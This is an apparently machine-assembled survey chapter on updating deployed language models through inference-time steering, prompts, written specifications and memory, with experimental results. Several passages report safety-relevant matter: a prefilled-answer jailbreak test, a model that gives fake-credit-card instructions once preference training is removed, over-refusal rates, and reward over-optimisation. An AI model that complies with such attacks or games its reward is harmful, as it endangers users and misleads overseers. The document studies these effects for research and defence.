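### A guide trained on comparisons

Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, remove the reward model from the process, much as DPO does for training. From some point in an answer, the frozen model writes its most likely ending and several random ones. A judge decides whether each random ending beats the most likely one. A small network, the guide, learns to predict the chance p of a win. The software then uses

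log( p / (1 − p) )

as the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is exactly the reward gap between the two endings. Training repeats the process from points that the guided model reaches, which keeps the data close to what the guide will see in use.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the guide raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 69.1% to 77.1%. A rival method reached 78.4% when it had access to the true correctness of each answer, but only 67.2%, below the unsteered model, when it used a reward model fitted to comparisons. This supports skipping the reward model, at least where fitting one is unstable.

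In the same experiment, the unsteered model scored 85.8% when it answered each question eight times and the most common answer was used. The guide raised that to only 86.2%. The guide also moved the policy further than the rival with true labels did (a KL divergence of 6.15 versus 2.65). The comparisons came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guide would learn from people.

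A path-finding puzzle gives stronger evidence that steering can do something fine-tuning can't. Given a graph with five branches, GPT-2 had learned to follow whichever branch the prompt listed first, and was right about 20% of the time. Fine-tuning with DPO reduced its accuracy to zero, while *PITA*'s guide raised it to 99.7% and controlled decoding to 98.6%. The frozen model already gave each correct path a reasonable probability, so the guide only had to select it.

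### Mixing a model with its reference

A developer who has kept the reference policy can steer without training anything. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the ratio of the trained policy to the reference, the basis of DPO's implicit reward. Raising this ratio to a power λ gives the policy that training would have produced with β/λ in place of β:

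π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^λ

In practice, the software runs both models and, for each token, adds λ times the trained model's raw score to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. The formula is exact for whole answers but approximate when applied token by token.

In the example, the original reference policy splits evenly, and training at β = 0.5 gives A 88%. Mixing the two equally (λ = 0.5) gives A 73%, the same as retraining with β = 1. Going beyond the trained model with λ = 2 gives A 98%.

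Liu and colleagues checked the approximation against models retrained at several values of β. The mixed and retrained models performed about equally well at summarizing Reddit posts, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. Mixing doubles the time and memory needed for each answer, so the researchers suggest using it to find a good β and then retraining once at that value. *DeRaDiff (2026)* extends the method to image generators for the same purpose.

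Mixing can strengthen or weaken the effect of the old preference training, but it can't add a new preference. Setting λ = 0 returns the example to an even split but also removes everything else the model learned from preference training. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it warned against doing so at λ = 1 and gave instructions at λ = 0. At λ = 10, the warning became garbled.

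In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio alone to choose among tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top one, picking the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. In 502 comparisons of answers from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, forty people preferred this method's answers to the model's ordinary ones 59% of the time. By reward-model scores, best-of-50 did not match the method on two datasets, but best-of-4 did on a third. Results were mixed with PPO-trained models.

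If A and B are single tokens in the running example, this method always answers A, because DPO raised A from 50% to 88% and lowered B. Favoring what DPO made more likely strengthens the effect of preference training that is still current, but makes this method the worst choice here once the preference has reversed.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network instead of the probabilities that come out. In its simplest form, a developer records the activity of one layer on texts that show a trait, such as brevity, and on texts that don't. The average difference between the two is a direction, v. While the model generates, the software adds a multiple of it to that layer's activity h:

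h_new = h + c · v

This needs no reward model and adds almost no delay. But c has no fixed relation to w, so the developer has to use trial and error to find the value of c that would turn 88% into 50%. The same direction may also shift other behaviour.

Adding v at every token is often unnecessary. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, describe newer versions that intervene only when a probe of the network's activity detects a likely error or untruth. They left such methods out of their experiments because most target a particular fault instead of alignment in general, which also makes activation steering hard to rank against the reward-based methods. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests after their refusals had weakened, so using steering to strengthen that recognition might restore the refusals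 without retraining.

### Learning one user's taste during use

In the methods so far, the guide is finished before the user arrives. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, train it on a single user's choices while that person uses the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The frozen model writes two answers to the user's prompt, both steered by a small reward network.
2. One answer follows the network's current estimate of the user's taste. The other gets a bonus for tokens whose reward the network is unsure about.
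3. The user picks the better answer.
4. The software refits the reward network to all the user's choices so far. This happens in the background, so the user doesn't wait for it.

Like the disagreement between networks in Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, the bonus makes the questions more informative.

GPT-4o simulated a user with a fixed preference for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 choices, and scores peaked after 40 to 60. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, an independent reward model scored the answers 14.7% higher on average than those of the best earlier method, though the two methods scored almost the same on Llama 3.1.

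Qu and colleagues' own test casts doubt on how much of *T-POP*'s gain comes from learning the user's preferences. They reversed some of the user's choices at random. The method scored 0.656 with no reversals and 0.451 with an untrained reward network. With half of the choices reversed, the comparisons contain no information on average about what the user likes, yet the score was still 0.610. Even with 90% reversed, it was 0.493. Chance may explain part of this, but the results suggest that the gain doesn't come only from matching the user's taste. When GPT-4o judged the answers, asking the frozen model to be concise beat its ordinary answers 88% of the time, the same rate as *T-POP*.

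The method also assumes that tastes don't change. It gives old and new choices equal weight, and Qu and colleagues leave long-term shifts in preference to future work. Discounting old choices, as non-stationary DPO does, would be a simple addition, but a single user makes few choices, and discounting would leave even less data to learn from.

### Steering within a safety limit

A reward for helpfulness can conflict with safety, and developers usually settle the conflict by choosing a penalty by hand. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, calculates the penalty instead. It uses one model for helpfulness, r, and another for harm, c, and steers with

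r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)

The developer sets a limit, τ, on the average harm score. The software samples answers to a small set of calibration prompts and finds the smallest λ that keeps the average within the limit. Average harm can only fall as λ rises, so the software can find this value by repeatedly halving the search range.

For example, suppose a frozen model gives a risky answer and a safe one equally often. The risky answer has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1, and the safe one scores 0 on both. When steered on helpfulness alone, with w = 1, the model gives the risky answer 88% of the time. If the limit on average harm is 0.2, the calculation sets λ to about 3.4, and the risky answer's frequency falls to 20%.

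Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion weights. With best-of-n sampling, the calculated λ fell where theory predicts. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. On 1,024 test prompts, scoring models rated LARA's Llama answers more helpful than those from the fine-tuning method SafeDPO, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which builds the same kind of limit into training, did better than every steering method.

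GPT-4o-mini's ratings were less favourable, hardly changing as λ rose from zero to well above the calculated value. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini treats helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its scores for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but it means the only evidence for the safety gain is automatic scores of the kind that LARA optimises. A test with human raters could settle whether the gain is real.

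The limit also guarantees less than it appears to. It applies to the average over all prompts, so a model could meet a limit of 0.2 by being harmful on one prompt in five and harmless on the rest. It is exact only for methods that choose among whole answers. It also depends on how closely the calibration prompts resemble the ones users send, and that resemblance changes over time.

### When steering goes too far

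Stronger steering increases the effect of mistakes in whatever guides it, such as a reward model. Suppose one answer in 100 is bad but the reward model wrongly gives it the top score. An unsteered model shows users a bad answer 1% of the time. Best-of-8 sampling does so about 8% of the time, and best-of-64 about 47%, because a larger sample is more likely to include a bad answer.

Lin and Zhang observed this pattern on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult questions across many subjects. As they increased n from 2 to 48, the reward of the chosen answers kept rising, while accuracy rose at first and then fell. This is the over-optimisation that Wolf and colleagues studied in training, but here it happens separately for each answer and does not change the weights.

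Token-level methods have the same problem with w. In Khanov and colleagues' experiments, average reward rose with w up to a point and then declined, even though the reward model that scored the outputs had also steered them. They suspect that a large w favours tokens with an immediate reward over a good complete answer. *T-POP* worked best at w = 1 and noticeably worse at 2 and 5. Values of w aren't comparable across methods because their reward scales differ, but these results show why a developer can't simply take w = 4 from the two-answer example.

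A strong setting also affects prompts that have nothing to do with the change. Suppose the frozen model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, and the new reward, which comes from users who dislike refusals, scores the harmful answer 2 points higher than the refusal. At w = 4, the steered model complies 75% of the time, even though its weights still favor refusal. Developers can limit the damage by steering only on chosen topics, capping the reward as Wang and colleagues do, or adding a harm score as in LARA.

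### Rare answers and gradient-guided search

Selecting among samples rarely produces an answer that the model almost never writes. If the frozen model gives the best answer once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-64 sampling has only about a 6% chance of including it. Reweighting can in theory make rare answers more likely, but ARGS scores only the k most likely tokens, so no value of w can lead it to a token outside that list.

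Lin and Zhang's gradient-guided search responds to this by using the reward model to propose tokens as well as to judge them. It works as follows:

1. The software watches how uncertain the frozen model is about each next token, and steps in only when the uncertainty passes a threshold.
2. It calculates the gradient of the reward with respect to the choice of token, which estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the score.
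3. It inserts the token with the highest estimate, and the frozen model continues from there until it is next uncertain.
4. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

They tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a reward model of the same size. In the safety test, an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and has the model continue it, which makes refusals rare.

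| Method | Successful attacks | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Time for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 minutes |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 minutes |
| Gradient-guided search | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 minutes |

The gradient helped most against attacks. When Lin and Zhang replaced the proposed tokens with ordinary samples, successful attacks rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about a point. This is consistent with the method's advantage coming from reaching rare answers. Its accuracy also kept rising at amounts of computation where best-of-n's had begun to fall. This may be because the method compares fewer than ten versions of each segment, so it is less likely to find one that the reward model scores too highly.

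The method has its own drawbacks. It refused 3.6% of harmless requests, which is less than the unsteered model's 6.0% but more than the 0.4% for best-of-64. On a smaller Llama model with a weaker reward model, successful attacks fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%. The gradient comes from the same imperfect reward model, so the search will also follow that model's errors. Steering of any kind also can't supply facts that are missing from both the frozen model and its guide.

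Even the fastest method in the table takes nearly four minutes a question, which is far too slow for a chat service. These times are for research code, though, and they vary widely. Lin and Zhang needed about two minutes for each short answer with ARGS, while Wang and colleagues needed 14 seconds for answers of similar length. On short answers, gradient-guided search lost its speed advantage and took about a quarter longer than best-of-64.

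### Who can steer a deployed model?

Most of these methods are available only to whoever runs the serving system. Best-of-n is an exception because it needs only finished answers, so a company that pays to use a model through an API can run it without the provider's help, at about n times the price. ARGS, controlled decoding and *PITA* need the probabilities of candidate tokens at every step and a way to change which token comes next. Activation steering needs access to the network's internal activity. Mixing needs the reference policy, which developers of closed models rarely release, although Liu and colleagues note that many open-weight models are available in both reference and fine-tuned versions.

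If a developer publishes the weights and relies on a guide for safety, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the guide and get the frozen policy with its old preferences. A developer who hosts the model can keep the guide in place for every user, but must pay to run it for every answer, whereas the cost of retraining doesn't depend on how many people use the result.

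## How much can prompts, written rules and memory update?

Most steering methods need access to token probabilities, but anyone who can edit the text a model receives can alter its answers without changing the weights. This text may be a line in the system prompt, a page of rules, a document that a search tool finds, a lesson saved from an earlier task, or a file of instructions for one kind of job.

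| Form of text | Who writes it | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, or a company building on the model | In the next conversation | Until someone edits it | Restore the old text |
| Specification in the prompt | Usually the developer | On the next request that includes it | While the software keeps adding it | Leave it out |
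| Specification used in training | The developer | With the next model release | As long as those weights are in service | Retrain, or go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Retrieved document | Whoever maintains the collection | When a search finds it | Until someone replaces it | Correct or delete it |
| Stored lesson | Usually the model, after a task | On the next task that retrieves it | Until a person or program removes it | Delete it, and anything derived from it |
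| Skill or instruction file | Users, developers or the agent | In the next session, or when a task calls for it | Until someone edits it | Restore an earlier version |

Speed is the main attraction. OpenAI's emergency prompt change to GPT-4o quickly reduced the flattery, while restoring the earlier weights took about a day.

Instruction files are common in coding. Claude Code, for example, starts each session by reading CLAUDE.md, a file where a team can record its conventions. A skill file covers a narrower job, such as preparing a quarterly report. The agent sees only a short description of the skill until it opens the file. This saves space in the context window but relies on the agent recognising when it needs the file.

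### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 and adds the new rule to its chatbot's system prompt. The model then receives the rule in every conversation, but its old behaviour returns as soon as someone removes the line.

A developer could instead train the rule in by self-distillation, where the model learns to match a copy of itself that has the rule in its prompt. The rule then takes up no room in the prompt and applies even when the shop forgets to include it. But nobody can simply delete the rule from the weights, and the model may have learned something slightly different from the rule, such as telling customers that every deadline is 14 days.

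How much a written rule can change the model's output also depends on earlier training. In the running example, the frozen policy gives A 88% and B 12%. An instruction that multiplies the odds of B by ten raises B to about 58%. If training had pushed A to 99.9%, the same instruction would raise B from 0.1% to only about 1%. Real instructions have no fixed multiplier, because training also determines how closely the model follows each kind of instruction.

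OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which developers and users can override the company's defaults but not its hard rules. Users can change the tone just by the way they write, but truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction. A company that builds on the model can update its chatbot's tone immediately by editing its prompt, but it can't use the prompt to relax a hard rule that has become too strict. OpenAI would have to decide to change the rule and, if the rule is in the weights, would probably have to train the model further.

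### How revisions reach GPT and Claude

OpenAI's Model Spec, like Anthropic's constitution, is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the result. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of what the models do. It gives several reasons why released models fall short. Training can lag behind a revision or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it never covers every situation that users create.

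OpenAI tested its models on scenarios drawn from its Model Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by newer policies. That part directly measures how outdated the older models are, since GPT-4o loses marks for breaking rules that didn't exist when OpenAI trained it.

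On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to handle situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version drops most of the style rules and adds guidance on using past chats and memories. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version and said it was testing new training methods to teach the values. A broad value is harder to add through a system prompt than a formatting rule, so this rewrite probably makes the Spec more dependent on training.

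Anthropic's approach also relies on training. Claude models use the constitution to produce training data, including conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic can use to train future versions. An AI judge that is given the current constitution can apply a principle written last month.

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* a "living document" and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website, but it doesn't describe any way for a revision to reach models already in service. Since each recent model ID refers to a fixed set of weights, a revision could change such a model's behaviour only if someone added it to the prompt. The version on the website may therefore be newer than the one Anthropic used to train the model a customer is running. Anthropic also warns that even a new model's behaviour might not always match the document.

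### Learning on the Job

Developers write specifications in advance, while a model builds its memory bank during use, saving lessons from its own tasks to search later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much a frozen model can improve this way, using Spark, a memory system their company makes.

The experiments used the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent can search about 700 policy documents and use tools that change a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, which a program checks. Even with the crucial documents placed in the prompt, the best published success rates are only about 40%.

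Each model attempted 97 tasks four times under up to three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent searches the policy documents but keeps nothing between attempts.
- **Experience.** After each attempt, the agent learns only whether it succeeded. It saves the action that worked, or a warning about the one that failed.
- **Instruction.** After a failure, the agent also sees the correct sequence of actions and saves a rule based on it.

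Each lesson takes the form "WHEN the customer is in this situation, THEN do this". The agent can save lessons only after the conversation has ended and been judged, which keeps it from storing a confident mistake partway through. A validator rejects any lesson that omits an essential detail of the correct solution, such as the exact name of a card.

The team ran Mistral Large, an open-weight model, under all three conditions. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 under only two, leaving out the experience condition because of the cost. It then gave each model the lessons the other had collected under instruction and allowed no further changes.

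| Model | Condition | Success rate over four attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| | Experience | 10.3% | 16 |
| | Instruction | 17.0% | 32 |
| | Sonnet's lessons | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| | Instruction | 39.7% | 62 |
| | Mistral's lessons | 31.4% | 46 |

Corrections helped much more than verdicts. Knowing only that an attempt failed rules out only one of many possible actions, so the experience condition mostly helped Mistral repeat successes it had found by chance. The averages also understate final performance, because they include each task's first attempt, made before the agent had any lesson about that task. Under instruction, Mistral's successes rose from 9 on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet's from 26 to 48.

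The gains came from repeating the same tasks. When the agent first tried the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task depends on its own rule. They argue that the memory does more than store answers, since each conversation unfolds differently and the lessons also help another model. Still, the experiment is evidence that an agent can learn to handle a recurring request, not that it gets better at banking tasks in general.

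Having the answer in memory was often not enough. Mistral received the correct actions after every failed attempt and still never solved 65 of the 97 tasks. It may not have found the right lesson, or may have misapplied it, or the customer may have taken the conversation in a different direction.

Retention was uneven. Under instruction, Mistral followed a success with another on its next attempt 65% of the time. This is hardly evidence of retention, because the rate was 61% even without memory, as successes cluster on the easiest tasks. Sonnet did better, with 83% under instruction and 70% without memory. Under experience, Mistral repeated 88% of its successes, but it had fewer of them and they were on easier tasks.

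### Wrong feedback and changed rules

The experiment didn't test noisy feedback, because the checker was always right. Tablan and colleagues treat noise as outside the paper's scope and point to other features of Spark that rank lessons by how reliable the system rates them and clean up the store. Customers and reviewers make mistakes, which would matter a great deal where success is rare. In the experience condition, Mistral succeeded in about 40 of 388 conversations. If 5% of the verdicts had been wrong, about 17 failures would have been marked as successes, along with 38 real successes. Nearly a third of the rules the agent saved as verified would then have been false.

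Such a rule could also be hard to change. The agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a lesson marked as verified, except to combine two similar-looking situations into one rule with two branches. This protects good lessons from a single bad conversation, but it would also protect a lesson that became wrong because the bank later changed its policy. The instructions do give the bank's documents priority over the agent's memories, which might resolve the conflict, but the experiment didn't test this because the bank's policy never changed. Each condition also ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

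### GEPA and ACE

In the banking study, the agent saved a lesson without checking that it helped. Automatic prompt optimisers add that check. GEPA is one of the best known, and its loop has four steps:

1. The model attempts a small batch of tasks with the current prompt.
2. A language model reads the records and any written feedback, works out what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt.
3. The software runs the revised prompt on the same batch and keeps it if the score improves.
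4. It tests the surviving prompts on a larger set of tasks and picks one to revise next. It keeps any prompt that does best on some of the tasks, even if its average is lower, so that a useful idea isn't lost early.

If the records show that the shop's chatbot promised refunds on old purchases, the revision might add "check the purchase date before you mention a refund".

ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains a list of separate lessons instead of one prompt. After a task, one call to the model identifies what helped or hurt, and another turns this into small additions or edits to the list. The software counts how often each lesson has been useful or harmful. Rewriting the whole text tends to make it shorter and vaguer with each pass, and editing one entry at a time avoids this.

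Testing a change before keeping it works only if the test is large enough. Suppose a prompt succeeds on 60% of tasks and the software tries 20 revisions that make no difference, each on a fresh sample of 50 tasks. By luck alone, the best revision will appear about 13 points better. The developer should therefore test that revision again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Ye and Benton tried this kind of reflective prompt optimisation on tasks with no clear right answer, with a stronger Claude model standing in for an expert. They compared the results with the gain from training a model directly on the expert's scores. Prompt optimisation recovered none of that gain for Qwen3-8B on writing short stories, and 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on planning alignment experiments. Training the models against a reward model fine-tuned on the expert's written judgements recovered about 80% and 100%,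 respectively.

They conclude that the best performance requires changing the weights. But the comparison was uneven, because the prompt optimiser used hundreds to thousands of expert judgements, while those training runs probably needed at least several thousand. When feedback is limited, a quarter of the gain for Haiku may be a reasonable trade-off.

### Can a growing context replace weight updates?

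Some researchers expect most updates to deployed models to be made in text. A team can read a memory bank, find a bad lesson and delete it, which it can't do with 8 billion weights. Text can also be reused with a different model, whereas an adapter fitted to one network is generally useless in another. The banking study supports this, since each model gained from the other's lessons. Mistral did better with Sonnet's complete set (28.9%) than on the last attempt with its own (24%).

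Supporters also expect the same text to become more effective as models improve, but there is little evidence for this so far. Corrections raised Sonnet's success rate by 15 percentage points and Mistral's by 11, although Mistral's relative increase was larger.

Reading a rule doesn't show that the model follows it, so someone still has to run the model with and without the rule and compare the answers. Deletion can also be incomplete. Spark combines related lessons into new ones, so a mistake may remain in a summary after its source is deleted.

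The first practical problem is length, since a thousand lessons of 60 tokens each would add 60,000 tokens to every request. The usual solution is to retrieve only the relevant lessons, but the search sometimes misses one. If ten lessons apply to a case and the search finds each of them 95% of the time, it finds all ten in only 60% of cases. A lesson general enough to be useful can also be applied by mistake to a situation that only looks similar, and two lessons for similar customers may require opposite actions.

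Summarising the context to save space also loses information. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction (shortening a long context) lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. An agent could lose an instruction never to touch the production database, even though its weights hadn't changed.

The deeper objection is that some skills can't be adequately written down. In one thought experiment, a model trained only on books from before 1930 is either given modern physics textbooks in its prompt or trained on them. Most people would expect the trained version to be the better physicist. This is an intuition, not a result, but the story-writing experiment supports it. Even with detailed criticism from an expert, Qwen's prompt optimiser found no prompt that improved the stories.

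How well prompts, written rules and memory can update preferences depends largely on whether anyone can describe what has changed. A new refund period or a wish for shorter answers fits in a sentence. A taste that people can recognise but not describe is much harder to write down, which is why developers collect comparisons.

Developers can try a lesson as text first, observe its effect, and train it into the weights if it works. Online Experiential Learning also trains its notes into the weights, but without first checking their effect. Training a lesson in frees space in the prompt, but removing the lesson then requires another round of training.

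## Which method suits which kind of change?

Most experiments so far compare an update method with similar ones, so they don't help a developer choose between editing a prompt and changing the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by a team that includes researchers from UC Berkeley and the investment firm Capital Fund Management, tests eight methods on the same sequences of changes.

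The study sorts changes along two axes, space and time. A change in space brings a new domain, such as biology questions after financial ones. With a change in time, the task stays the same but the right answers change. Some answers change all at once, as when a town elects a new mayor, and others shift slowly amid a lot of noise. An agent can also change its own surroundings, so its earlier actions become part of the next task.

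### Eight methods under one protocol

At each stage of a sequence, the model receives new data and the method makes its update, which may change the prompt, the weights or anything else. The team then tests the result on every stage, past and future. The methods are:

- the prompt optimisers GEPA and ACE
- ordinary supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation
- GRPO and a DPO-style method that learns from the model's own better and worse answers
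- two forms of context compression, Cartridges and In-Place Test-Time Training

Most tests use Qwen3-8B, with about 500 training examples per stage. A weight update took at most an hour on eight H100 chips.

If R(i,j) is the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, and R(0,j) is the original model's accuracy, the new measure here is

forward transfer = average of R(k−1,k) − R(0,k)

Forward transfer shows whether earlier training stages prepared the model for a stage it hasn't trained on. If the original model scores 40% on biology, and 45% after training only on tool use and finance, forward transfer to biology is 5 points.

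This self-distillation uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so training pulls the student towards its earlier outputs. It differs from the version that kept old skills so well in Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' experiments.

### New domains

The domains come in order: tool use, financial questions, then biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern, slightly less severely. Self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

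However, the protocol puts prompts at a disadvantage because it carries a single prompt through all three stages, each task requires a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could lose the finance marks just by specifying the wrong format. A company could avoid this with almost no extra effort by saving its finance prompt and loading it for finance questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using one evolving prompt for several jobs than against using prompts in general.

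### Changed facts

To study changes over time, the team compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of the three stages had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for validation. The team used another 50 facts that never changed to check for damage.

GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's fell further, from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model, with a best gain of 6.2, and the team concludes that online reinforcement learning adapts best to new knowledge.

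That conclusion rests on very few answers. With 50 questions, 1.6 points is less than one question and 6.2 points is about three. GEPA's optimiser was rewarded for its results on the validation set, and the study lists no separate test set, so GEPA's lead may partly reflect tuning to the same questions. Some of the "changes" are also doubtful. The expected answer to one item is Buenos Aires as São Paulo's twinned city, but a city can have several twins.

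The team built a cleaner version that discards cosmetic edits and gives partial credit. There, self-distillation no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO and the DPO-style method both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model. These results support the claim that self-distillation is slow to replace outdated facts, but not the claim that it corrupts the others. No method came close to getting most of the changed facts right. The comparison didn't include a search tool, which could have looked up the current page.

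### Weak signals and chains of actions

In another sequence, the model reads a company's annual report and predicts whether its shares will rise or fall over the next 30 days. The stages run from 2015 to 2020, and the original model is right about half the time.

GRPO got worse on both past and future years. If a share rises for reasons unrelated to the report, GRPO still reinforces the answers that predicted a rise. GEPA added generic advice about financial analysis and also did worse on future years. Self-distillation stayed near 50% on past years and reached about 62% on future ones, and the DPO-style method did not get worse either. But by the end of the sequence only one future year is left, with 50 reports, and random guessing would get 31 or more of them right (62%) about 6% of the time. GRPO's trouble with noise is easier to believe than self-distillation's accuracy on future years,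 because a clear mechanism explains it.

Prompts did better than fine-tuning in a sequence of Gmail tasks, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40.0%. Lessons about one app probably apply to most tasks in it, so a growing list of lessons suits this kind of change. However, the test of ACE had no held-out chains, so some of the gain may come from repeating the same tasks.

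### Context compression

When a model reads a prompt, the server stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the prompt. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens.

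A cartridge is a much smaller cache that developers train in advance:

1. The model reads part of the text and writes questions and answers about it.
2. Self-distillation on those conversations adjusts the numbers in the small cache, with a copy of the model that can see the text as the teacher. The model's weights stay frozen.
3. The server loads the finished cache at the start of each request.

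On long-document benchmarks, cartridges performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory, and they let the server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100s. The self-written questions are essential, because a cache trained on the raw text could recite it but answered other kinds of question poorly.

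*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model adjust some of its own weights while it reads. In the eight-method comparison, the software reset these changes after each input, so they could not accumulate.

Neither method learned much in the comparison, and cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the original model on changed facts. However, the domain tasks mostly required skills, whereas a cartridge is designed to replace a document in the prompt. The team also started each cartridge from random text. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, this scored four points lower on a medical benchmark than starting from the opening of the document. Context compression is therefore best seen as a cheaper way to serve a long text, with about the same strengths as having the text in the prompt.

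### From facts to preferences

The comparison did not test preferences or values. Its warning about noisy rewards should still apply to them, since people's reactions are noisy too. Its ranking of methods on facts is a weaker guide, because a changed fact usually has one new answer, while users can disagree about tone without any of them being wrong.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested a reversal directly. Their method compares the probability of each token in an answer before and after the model sees the user's next message, o:

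A_t = log( π(y_t | x, o, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Training makes tokens with a positive A_t more likely and tokens with a negative A_t less likely. For example, if the user complains that they wanted only a yes or no, the words in the explanation become less likely next time.

When a simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model quickly reversed its behaviour. With fixed preferences, the trained model beat the original in more than 95% of comparisons after 200 interactions. It performed as well as or better than the original model with a full description of the user in its prompt. This method is also a form of self-distillation, so self-distillation isn't always slow to change. It probably adapts quickly here because the teacher has just read the user's objection. Kleine Buening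 and colleagues acknowledge that the same responsiveness would let a user train the model towards unsafe answers.

Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, compared how several methods handle changes in users' preferences. Their own method uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the adapter weights for another model. It keeps a compact summary of each user and generates a new adapter whenever new interactions arrive, which took between 62 and 162 milliseconds on average. In the test, simulated film fans first showed which of four genres they liked. A later batch of ratings reversed some of these preferences and gave no information about others.

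On reversed preferences, *WASP* was right 100% of the time, compared with 51.4% for fine-tuning an adapter on each user's history and 50.3% for putting the whole history in the prompt. Guessing would get 50%. On unmentioned preferences, the three methods were right 99.7%, 64.7% and 55.2% of the time, respectively.

This is the right kind of test, because it rewards both updating preferences and keeping them. But it is weak evidence of how well prompts can handle a change of mind. With the full history in its prompt, the model was right only 59.9% of the time even on preferences the user had just confirmed, so it was barely using the history. The hypernetwork had also trained on 96,000 episodes of the same kind. On real Amazon reviews, its lead over per-user fine-tuning was small (0.336 against 0.326 on a measure of word overlap).

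Other results also suggest that a record of preferences isn't always enough. In *PEARL* (2026), where an assistant resolves calendar conflicts, a memory of strategies reduced the average error only from 0.45 to 0.41, and reinforcement learning reduced it further. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that an accurate preference history in the prompt had almost no effect across eight models. Examples in the prompt helped with revised preferences but hurt with established ones, mostly because they made the models hedge more in both cases.

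The effect of training on one preference after another also varies. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that successive rounds of DPO sometimes weakened earlier preferences and sometimes strengthened them, depending on how the objectives were related, how strong the signal was and which objective came first. None of these experiments tests whether a model trained on a change in values, such as a new view of when a medical answer needs a warning, applies that change to cases it hasn't seen.

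### The methods side by side

The training times below are for models with 8 billion weights and don't include testing before release.

| Family | Time to take effect | Cost per update | Cost per query | How to undo it | Can people read it? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and optimised prompts | Next request | One edit, or many model calls | Grows with the text | Restore the old text | Yes | Old instructions pile up and conflict |
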